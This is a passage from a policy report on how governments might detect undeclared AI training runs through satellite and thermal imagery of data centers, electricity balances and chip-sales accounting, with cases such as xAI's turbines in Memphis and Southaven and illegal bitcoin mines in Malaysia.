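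Nesov's figures are guesses, but the distinction behind them is sound. Developers tend to use efficiency gains to build more capable models, so the largest runs may still need enormous sites even as the energy needed for any fixed capability falls. A government concerned only with the most advanced models at any moment can concentrate on the biggest sites, but one concerned with a particular danger, such as help with building a weapon, has to look for smaller and smaller sites.

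Lowering the legal threshold makes the search harder in the same way. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers start at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. A run of 10^25 operations would take about 10 GWh on the hardware in the example, or 14 MW for a month.

Other proposals do not require a count of operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a plan from OpenAI's chief scientist to base limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later stages of training. Anthropic would prefer to combine several tests of the finished model with outside evaluators who have access to the company's internal work. Neither loss nor capability has a fixed relation to heat or electricity, so an observer outside the facility could not check such limits.

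## Finding data centers by their heat and cooling equipment

Satellites cannot measure a training run directly, but satellites and aircraft can photograph the cooling equipment, which is large and usually outdoors. Analysts can estimate how much power a site can use from the number and size of its cooling units, and can tell whether it is running from the temperature of its surfaces. Both methods work well on large sites that analysts already know about, but are much worse at finding unannounced sites, especially small ones.

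### From fans to megawatts

A building that uses 100 MW has to get rid of 100 MW of heat. If it does so by blowing air over hot pipes, the heat removed each second is

heat = air density × specific heat of air × volume of air per second × temperature rise

Removing 1 MW of heat with air that warms by 10 °C takes 83 m³ of air per second. A 100 MW site would have to move about 8,300 m³ per second, more than three Olympic swimming pools' worth. Cooling towers, which evaporate water, need less air, but they are also large and need open air around them.

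Epoch AI estimates the power and computing capacity of AI data centers from their cooling equipment. According to its *Methodology*, the researchers look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby, which together set a data center apart from a warehouse or factory. They want images with pixels of 30 cm or less, because these show how many fans each cooling unit has.

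They then estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and the model predicts a unit's capacity from the type of cooling, the number and width of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas turn this into power:

power for computing equipment = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

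total power = power for computing equipment × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the ratio of a site's total power capacity to the part that serves computing. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence.

At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m wide, and the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document for the site lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW by standard industry conversions.

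The computing equipment at such a site would use somewhat less than the cooling capacity, say 190 MW. The last step is to divide this by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. The table shows how the answer depends on the hardware. (Google mostly uses its own chips, so the figures illustrate the method and are not estimates for Omaha.)

| Hardware | Power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents in 190 MW |
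|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 servers at rated power | 1,450 W | 131,000 |
| Same efficiency as Amazon's New Carlisle site | 1,270 W | 150,000 |
| Same efficiency as Colossus 2 | 850 W | 224,000 |

Identical fans could therefore serve clusters that differ in computing power by a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI narrows the range by checking which chips the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. An investigator who has found an undeclared site may not know the owner, and then can't narrow the range this way.

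### How good the estimates are

Product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI's estimates have been much closer in practice. They were nearly perfect in the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity, and between 77% and 118% of a reference value in the others. But Epoch AI had tuned the model using that reference data, so its errors on new cases are probably larger. A separate Epoch AI analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which for a 190 MW site means between about 136 and 266 MW.

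Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes far larger errors. When the researchers analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. They noticed the error because 1.5 GW was implausible for a building of that size, but they might not have noticed if the estimate had been 300 MW and the true figure 150 MW.

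Evidence other than images also helps in estimating a data center's power. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports of the site's power and others from models of cooling and chips. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. An undeclared site would have no company reports and perhaps no permits, so analysts would have to estimate its power from images alone.

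The method doesn't work at all on some buildings. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as each rack of chips uses more power. Cooling units also indicate only how much computing a site can support. A site with a hundred chillers looks the same from above whether its chips are training a model, serving customers or idle.

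### Confirming sites and finding them

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases, and then uses images to locate and measure them. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by chance, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft buildings while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

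A search without such leads would be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* prices commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per km². At $15, one pass over a country the size of Jordan would cost about $1.3 million, and one over the contiguous United States about $120 million. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10 m pixels, fine enough to show cleared land and new buildings but not cooling fans. The Federation, a US nonprofit with long experience of interpreting images of nuclear sites, considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch.

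Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described 13 large US sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 3, 2026, the hub covered an estimated 46%, though the true figure could be between 30% and 79%. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary sites that the researchers have not reached yet, since they concentrate on large and recent ones. Data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing capacity.

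A gravity map includes the effect of every well in a region, but a total compiled from images includes only the data centers that somebody has recognized, so a missed one creates no unexplained difference between the total and the known sites.

### Announcements and images at Ajman

Images are more useful for checking a company's statements about a known site. The Federation's analyst, who had also worked on Epoch AI's database, compared announcements by Khazna, a large Middle Eastern data center builder, with images of its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each.

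| Khazna's announcement | What images show |
|---|---|
| October 15, 2024: construction has begun | October 14: a marked-out perimeter and disturbed ground |
| April 21, 2025: the steel structures are complete | April 3: unfinished foundations. May 28: foundation work still under way. August 22: steel nearing completion |
| Site to operate by the third quarter of 2025 (announced in October 2024) | November 13, 2025: progress on the roof |

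The first announcement was accurate and the second was about four months early. The last image before the April announcement was 18 days old, but the May image shows that builders did not finish the steel in those 18 days. By April, Khazna had also moved the expected completion of the first phase to December 2026, a date the Federation finds more realistic.

The discrepancy between the press release and the photograph may be innocent. As the analyst acknowledges, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company was also promoting a project, not reporting to a regulator. Still, the case shows that analysts can use free and cheap images to check a construction schedule to within a month or two.

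Visible images record construction better than any other stage, because large changes happen in the open over many months. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of racks the building will hold. Once the site is running, little changes outside except the cars in the parking lot.

### What a thermal image measures

To tell whether a finished site is running, analysts can turn to infrared. Every surface gives off radiation, and a warmer one gives off more. Per square meter, it emits

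radiation = emissivity × 5.67 × 10^-8 × temperature^4

with the temperature in kelvins. Emissivity is the surface's output as a share of what a perfect emitter would give off. At ordinary outdoor temperatures this radiation is strongest at a wavelength of about 10 micrometers, roughly twenty times that of visible light, so a sensor can record it at night.

*A Framework for Automated Multi-Source Satellite Data Analytics and LLM-Based Report Generation* (2026) describes how to calculate surface temperature from Landsat readings. The analyst first converts the sensor's reading into radiance, the amount of radiation that arrived, and then into brightness temperature, the temperature at which a perfect emitter would produce that radiance. Correcting for emissivity and the atmosphere then gives the temperature of the surface. Bare metal has low emissivity, so a shiny roof can look much colder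 than it is.

The pixels must also be small, because a sensor averages everything within a pixel and a small hot object barely raises the average of a large one. The table gives the apparent warming for three sensors if 1,000 m² of cooling equipment is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings.

| Sensor | Thermal pixel | Warming in the pixel | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS, on NASA's Terra satellite | 1 km | 0.01 °C | About daily |
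| Landsat 9 | 100 m | 1 °C | Every 16 days |
| HotSat-2, from the British company SatVu | 3.5 m | 10 °C | On request, day or night |

The intervals for MODIS and Landsat come from *Optimizing Urban Critical Green Space Development Using Machine Learning* (2025). Users often receive Landsat's thermal data on a 30 m grid, but the finer grid adds no detail. A dark parking lot and a pale roof can differ by far more than 1 °C on a sunny morning, so Landsat would rarely single out a data center by its cooling equipment. HotSat-2, which SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, has pixels about 800 times smaller in area and can distinguish individual pieces of equipment.

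Even a sharp thermal image is a poor guide to how much power a site uses, because very little of the heat leaves as radiation. Near 27 °C, a surface 10 °C warmer than its surroundings emits about 61 extra watts per square meter. If a 100 MW site has 20,000 m² of roof and equipment this warm, the extra radiation comes to 1.2 MW, or about 1% of the heat. Moving air and water vapor carry off nearly all the rest, which the sensor does not record. Thermal images can still show which parts of a site are active.

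SatVu (2025) published a 3.5 m resolution image of a large site in Rockdale, Texas, and reported that it distinguished chillers, transformers and electrical yards in use from dormant ones. SatVu sells such images, so it has an interest in a favorable reading. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, whose chips and fans run around the clock and give off the same kind of heat as an AI cluster. An investigator could not tell from the image that the chips had never trained a model.

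How a building's temperature changes over a day might help distinguish data centers from some other buildings. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center in use may stay within a narrow temperature range because its chips and cooling run constantly, whereas an ordinary roof warms by day and cools at night. Testing this requires both day and night images, so a sensor that takes images on request has an advantage. But a bitcoin mine or a cold store might have an equally steady temperature.

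### Hot turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Thermal images show much more clearly whether a gas turbine is running than whether a chiller is. A turbine's exhaust is hundreds of degrees while it runs, and the turbine cools to air temperature after it stops. In Memphis, thermal images of turbines contradicted an official's account of an AI data center.

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, built the site, Colossus, in a former factory in 2024. By June 2024 it had at least 16 gas turbines with a capacity of 105 MW, according to a letter to Elon Musk from the senior Democrat on the House energy committee (Pallone 2026). The county health department considered the turbines exempt from permits. In January 2025 the company applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

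That April a local environmental group photographed the site from an aircraft and counted 35 turbines. The mayor, Paul Young, said he had been in touch with xAI. "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on," he said, adding that the others were in storage, according to e-mc2.gr's *Elon Musk’s xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer*, a repost of a Guardian report. Days later the group flew over again with a thermal camera. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* (2025) reports that 33 of the 35 were giving off significant heat.

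The claim about 15 turbines came from the mayor, who said he was relaying what xAI had told him, and the company may have put it differently. The images come from a single flight, so they cannot show how often each turbine ran, and a turbine that had just shut down would still be warm. But if 20 turbines had been in storage, it is very hard to explain why 18 of them were hot.

The difference also affects estimates of computing. If the turbines were all about the size of the first 16, then 15 would produce roughly 100 MW and 33 would produce over 200. Someone who accepted the mayor's account could have missed more than 100 MW, a large part of what the 10^26 run in the earlier example needed.

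The outcome was less clear than the images. The Federation says the 35 turbines clearly violated permits for 15 that xAI received in 2024, but the dates in Pallone's letter contradict this. The company applied in January 2025 and received its permit on July 2, so no limit of 15 was in force during the flights. A consultant for xAI, quoted in Willison (2025), argued that temporary sources need no permit if they stay for up to 364 days. The Law Center rejects that reading, and two weeks after the county issued the permit, it appealed on behalf of the civil rights organization NAACP (2025) and another group. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12 turbines, which fits the permit.

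The same argument then arose across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where the company placed the turbines for its second site, Colossus 2. The three features that Epoch AI looks for are easy to miss at this site. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies the chip industry, noted that a picture of Colossus 2 shows no substation and no turbines because the power plant is in the neighboring state. Anyone judging the building by its surroundings might have thought it had no power.

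Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that journalists flew a thermal drone over Southaven in late January 2026 and found 15 turbines running without permits. Two weeks earlier, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had reaffirmed that portable turbines need permits. Mississippi's regulators did not deny that the turbines were running, but replied that state law classed them as mobile and exempted them for a limited time. According to Pallone, the number of turbines grew from 27 in March to at least 60 in June, with a combined capacity of 1,445 MW. That is enough for Colossus 2, whose 946 MW of computing equipment would need about 1,320 MW in total at Epoch AI's default ratio of 1.4.

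The NAACP sued, and on October 30, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), which relies on news reports. The court has not yet decided whether the company broke the law. The images showed within days which turbines were running, but the dispute over what the rules required has lasted most of a year.

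### A harder test on the seabed

Turbines in the open are a nearly ideal target for a thermal camera. Teague and colleagues analyzed one of the worst targets, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed at a depth of about 35 m, where current commercial underwater data centers operate. Their September 2026 analysis consists of calculations, not a field trial. They assume the cluster runs at 200 MW. An underwater site off Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026, about 1% of that.

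The heat would enter the sea over roughly 2 to 9 hectares and mix as it rose through tens of meters of moving water. By the calculation in the previous section, an ordinary coastal current would keep the surface warming within natural variation, which is 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in fairly stable ocean basins.

Researchers once used satellites to follow the warm plume from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant for up to 100 km. But that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and, like other nuclear plants, releases roughly two units of heat for every unit of electricity it produces. It discharged some 60 times as much heat as the cluster, and the warm water entered the sea at the surface from a single point.

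Sharper sensors would not help much either. HotSat-2 records wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometers, which suit hot objects. Measuring sea temperature to a fraction of a degree requires two readings at longer wavelengths, near 11 and 12 micrometers. Water vapor in the air absorbs more at 12 micrometers, so analysts can use the difference between the readings to correct for it. The satellites that take both readings have much coarser pixels than HotSat-2. Landsat's 100 m pixels are also too coarse for a small patch, and clouds often block the view.

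Teague and colleagues think a monitor would have a much better chance of detecting the cluster while it was under construction. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can pick out those that stop broadcasting. The steel capsules for the chips would come from a few shipyards, which satellites can also watch.

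This works only if someone is watching at the right time. A cable laid before an agreement began, or one that looks like part of an ordinary commercial project, would raise no suspicion. Repairs would give another chance to detect the site, since large clusters break down often and each repair would bring a vessel back to the same place.

### Where small sites disappear

On land, the main limit on detection is the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how a site's cooling equipment changes as the site gets smaller, assuming about 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

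| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Where else it appears in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of commercial buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Packaged units: 43% of commercial buildings, with 58% of floor space |

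A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 m². Cooling towers are rare on buildings that small, so they would look unusual. A cluster a tenth of that size would use air-cooled chillers, because cooling towers would no longer be economical. The much larger Abilene site also uses air-cooled chillers, but far more of them. A typical air-cooled chiller removes about 1 MW of heat, so a 100 MW site needs roughly a hundred, in long rows, while a 1 MW site needs one or two, like a hospital or a hotel. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12 m shipping container.

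The evidence that images work above 10 MW comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to distinguish data centers from other buildings. It found every data center in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. This pattern fits the argument about cooling equipment, but four sites is a small sample. A classifier that could find half of all small data centers would still miss all four one time in sixteen. The results also do not show where between 3.2 and 10 MW the classifier starts to fail.

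The perfect score above 10 MW is also limited evidence of reliability, because a method that missed one large site in ten would still find twenty in a row about one time in eight. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis. They add that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than open researchers.

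If images can reveal only sites of roughly 10 MW or more, they could help enforce a training limit of 10^26 operations much better than one of 10^24. A site with 1,000 H100s would draw far less than 10 MW and could reach 10^24 operations in a month. More efficient hardware makes images less useful at either limit. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, a site just under 10 MW could hold nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 7,000 if it used actual H100s.

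All of this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think an operator who tried might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the top of that range would be difficult, and they describe concealment as under-investigated. Clymer's sample can't show how well concealment works, because it includes only data centers that have been found. Colossus occupies a building that was a factory for years, so the building's outline gives little sign of its current use.

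Aircraft would take more detailed images than satellites, but a government hiding a data center can close its airspace. Satellites need no permission, but their images also show only the outside of a building. Baker and colleagues therefore expect images to be most useful together with inspections of suspicious sites, though they doubt that inspections would find a well-hidden data center whose operators keep it secret. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that no hidden data center exists. Koopmanschap and Barten use sales records instead of images to set an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Those records leave on the order of a million AI chips unaccounted for.

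## Accounting for electricity and chips

Sales records and electricity statistics let an investigator look for undeclared training runs without first identifying a building. The investigator adds up the electricity or chips that suppliers delivered, subtracts every known use and examines what remains, much as hydrologists subtract snow, soil moisture and surface water from total water storage to find groundwater. Both totals are much larger than any single training run, so a small percentage error in either could hide a run or suggest one that doesn't exist.

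### The electricity balance

For a country over a given period, the balance is

unexplained load = generation + imports − exports − grid losses − known loads

Each term has its own error. If the errors are independent, they add in quadrature:

error = √(generation error² + trade error² + loss error² + known-load error²)

Power plants in the United States generate more than 4,000 TWh a year, an average of about 457 GW. An error of 1% in that total is 4.6 GW, equal to 33 sites like the 140 MW one in the worked example. Underestimating grid losses could alone cause an error this large. The wires lose roughly 5% of the power, about 23 GW, so an estimate a fifth too low would make 4.6 GW of losses look like load.

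Uncertainty about how much power known data centers use adds a similar error. Epoch AI puts the total capacity of the 96 AI data centers it covers, most of them in the United States, at 19.6 GW. Their average use could be 60% to 80% of that, a difference of 3.9 GW, or another 28 sites of 140 MW.

Annual statistics hide a run even better, because the run lasts only a month. Its 97 GWh is about 0.002% of a year's generation.

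The balance becomes much more useful over a smaller area. The table assumes a 1% error throughout. The New York City figure comes from Epoch AI, and the substation and feeder (a line that serves a neighborhood) are examples.

| Area of the balance | Load | 1% error | 140 MW site as share of load | 1 MW site as share of load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, average | 457 GW | 4.6 GW | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
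| New York City, peak | 11 GW | 110 MW | 1.3% | 0.01% |
| Large substation | 300 MW | 3 MW | 47% | 0.3% |
| Local feeder | 10 MW | 0.1 MW | Too large to connect | 10% |

A 140 MW site would be too small to detect in the national figures, would barely exceed the error for a large city, and would account for nearly half the load at its substation. A 1 MW site, which could hold about 1,000 H100-equivalents, is noticeable only in the load on its own feeder.

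However, a data center that pays for its electricity leaves no gap in the utility's accounts, because its consumption is metered and billed. A gap appears only if someone takes power without paying, or if the verifier has the utility's total but not its list of customers. For a paying site, the verifier has to work out which known customer is running an AI cluster.

### Which customers look like data centers

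Computing clusters use a lot of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten examined whether utility records could identify clusters by this steady load. They conclude that a 10 MW cluster is visible to its utility but hard to distinguish from many other customers.

Other data centers are the most obvious lookalikes. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW, a figure Koopmanschap and Barten use. This is a 70% interval and probably an undercount, because the data miss many company-owned and Chinese facilities. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. The largest reach 500 MW, more than three times the load in the worked example. Aluminum smelters,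 chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses also run continuously.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Power | Data centers at least this large, worldwide | Other customers with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
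| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone |

A list of a few thousand customers above 10 MW is still useful, because inspectors could visit them all in a year or two. They could also rule out most of them using public information, since sites such as smelters are easy to identify. A list of every customer above 0.1 MW would be too long to check this way. More detailed measurements of how a load varies may distinguish training from other continuous uses, but inspectors would need access to more than monthly bills.

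Only the utility can supply the list. A government can order the utility to hand over its records when looking for a run inside its own borders, or to withhold them when hiding one. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see power monitoring as a complement to satellites, which need no permission. A cluster in an old factory may look ordinary from above but use far more electricity than a warehouse would, so using both methods leaves fewer candidates than using either alone.

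An operator can also avoid the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this relatively easy at any scale, and policies that encourage data centers to generate their own power may make doing so look normal. SpaceXAI's turbines for Colossus 2 already have more capacity than the site needs.

If a site generates its own electricity, its fuel has to be accounted for instead. If gas turbines turn 38% of their fuel's energy into electricity, a 140 MW site burns about 0.8 million m³ of gas a day. That requires a pipeline, whose owner meters the flow, and a thermal camera can easily detect the hot exhaust. Solar panels need no fuel, but enough of them to supply an average of 140 MW would cover about 10 km².

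### Malaysia's illegal bitcoin mines

The hunt for cryptocurrency mines that steal electricity is the closest existing practice to a search for undeclared computing. Malaysia's state-owned utility, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 premises that stole power for mining between 2020 and August 2025, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). The utility put its losses at 4.57 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) or more.

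Police and officials search for illegal Bitcoin mines mainly by looking for heat, electricity use and noise. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes drones that fly over rows of shops and abandoned houses looking for unexpected heat, while police carry handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. Residents also report bird noises, which turn out to be recordings that miners play to cover the sound of their machines. The miners install heat shields against the drones and move between empty buildings.

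These mines were small. At an assumed price of 0.50 ringgit a kilowatt-hour, they stole about 9.1 TWh in total. That is an average of 184 MW over the 68 months, only a little more than the single 140 MW site. It is also about 660 MWh for each of the 13,827 premises, so a mine that ran for a year before its discovery would have drawn about 75 kW. That is less than Koopmanschap and Barten's smallest cluster, which they think has no distinctive power signature.

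The Malaysian authorities still found thousands of such sites, partly because they had evidence besides utility bills. Stolen power shows up as a gap between the electricity supplied to an area and the electricity billed there. Tampering with wiring is itself an offense, so inspectors do not have to establish what the machines are computing. Police could also enter the buildings. None of this would help much against an AI developer that pays for its electricity. Electricity is such a small part of the cost of a training run that stealing it would not be worth the risk of losing the servers.

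Neither news report describes investigators finding a mine by tracing an unexplained loss on the grid, though the utility is moving toward this method. The Block reports that the utility has turned to smart-meter monitoring and built a database of suspect premises. With smart meters, a utility can calculate the electricity balance for a single street transformer by comparing the power it delivers with the sum of its customers' readings.

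The number of mines found also does not indicate how many the authorities missed. The Star reported that authorities logged about 3,000 cases of mining-related theft in 2025 by early October, and that theft was accelerating. Better detection could explain the rise, but so could the high price of bitcoin.

Cryptocurrency mining is legal in Malaysia if the operator obtains power properly and pays taxes, so a conspicuous mine isn't necessarily breaking the law. Miners moved into ElementX Mall, a largely empty shopping complex overlooking the Strait of Malacca, in early 2022. They had left by early 2025, after a TikTok video of the operation went viral.

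### The chip balance

Advanced AI chips come from a few factories, while electricity comes from thousands of power plants. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast type that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today.

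China's production is the main exception to this pattern, and it is small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers, partly because the supply chain is so narrow and partly because developers may learn to train one model across many sites. The balance is

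unaccounted chips = chips made − unsold stock − retired chips − chips traced to an owner

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, which estimates sales from company revenue, analysts' reports and the press, then assigns the chips to owners. They give a total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them:

20.2 − 15.7 = 4.5 million

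Epoch AI assigns 1.12 million of this remainder to Chinese customers. The other 3.36 million belong partly to smaller companies it can name and partly to owners it cannot identify.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. These figures are not counts of physical chips, since one of Google's newest chips counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

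Most of the 3.36 million probably have ordinary owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own hardware, and research organizations such as the US national laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million with no known owner.

### How firm the remainder is

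The remainder includes every error in the estimates, just as the groundwater residual does.

| Source of error | Effect on the balance |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI estimates sales instead of counting chips | Total may be too high or too low |
| Chip companies record revenue when they deliver to a server assembler, and installation can take weeks or months more | Chips in transit look missing |
| The estimates leave out unsold stock at Nvidia and other sellers | Chips may exist that the total omits |
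| The estimates do not subtract retired chips | Total is slightly too high |
| The estimates cover only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | Total omits smaller designers |

The first error is the largest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports 90% intervals that mostly span about a factor of two. The errors should partly cancel across many chips and quarters, but even a 1% error in the total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice the size of a cluster that could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month.

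A single accounting mistake has already produced an error as large as the supposed hidden stock. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, according to its *Changelog*. The mistake inflated both "Other" and the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. These double-counted Oracle chips could have been mistaken for evidence of hidden clusters.

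Even if the remainder is right, it only loosely limits how much hidden computing can exist. A million H100-equivalents could complete 10^26 operations in about three days and 10^27 in a month. In one place, they would form a cluster nearly as large as Colossus 2, the largest known site by computing power. At that site's efficiency, the chips would draw about 850 MW, or 1.0 to 1.2 GW with cooling, which would be extremely hard to hide from satellite images and electricity records. If they were spread over 100 sites, each site would need about 10 MW, near the size below which satellite images stop being reliable.

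The limit will also loosen if the unexplained share stays the same, because the total is growing. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s.

Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch AI had located 15% of the chips, but that figure is older than their total. It comes from November 2025, when the 13 sites in Epoch AI's data held about 2.5 million of some 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives both the located amount and the total for March 31, 2026, when known sites held 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 26%. At that point, at least 10 million H100-equivalents had a known owner but no publicly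 known location. The gap is smaller under the wider coverage that Epoch AI reported in December.

Knowing who owns a chip is not enough to identify the developer using it. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A verifier who knew every owner would still need the cloud companies' records to find out who had trained what.

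### Chips that went missing

Smugglers have already hidden large numbers of chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. That is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

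The estimate combines two measures of the same flow. The first starts from public allegations in indictments and news investigations, which cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false allegations, then scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the volume each sells, which gave about 700,000.

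The two results look close, but their intervals (180,000 to 1.6 million and 230,000 to 2.3 million) are so wide that a clear disagreement would have been surprising. The scaling also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

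The clearest example of a chip balance covers a single company, Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia cataloged the equipment across Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000.

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips

Epoch AI converts the missing chips to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in less than a month. The comparison is strong because one figure comes from shipments and the other from a count on the ground. But chips may have been in transit or in storage, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found possible ties to China in Megaspeed's complex ownership.

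In the largest criminal case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, about 141,000 H100-equivalents, through an intermediary. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, but the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that did.

A comparison of customs records by Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted entirely of AI servers with the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may be innocent, since two countries often record the same trade differently, for instance when goods pass through a third port. Still, each government compiled its figure without knowing that anyone would compare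 the two, so this check is closer to the groundwater comparisons than an estimate based on indictments is.

Nvidia no longer disputes that chips were diverted. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted after 11 hours of questioning in the House of Representatives that some chips had ended up in China. He says Nvidia did not know. A Republican senator has asked for letters from the Commerce Department that would show what the government had told the company. On December 3, 2026, senators from both parties questioned Huang about the sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

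Nvidia's sales records identify the first buyer, but a chip can change hands several times after that. A balance based on sales can therefore attribute a chip to a cloud company in Singapore when it is running in a data center in China.

### Checking where chips are

Some chips could report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a private key, and the server times the response. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond, so the round trip sets a maximum distance:

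maximum distance = 150 km × response time in milliseconds

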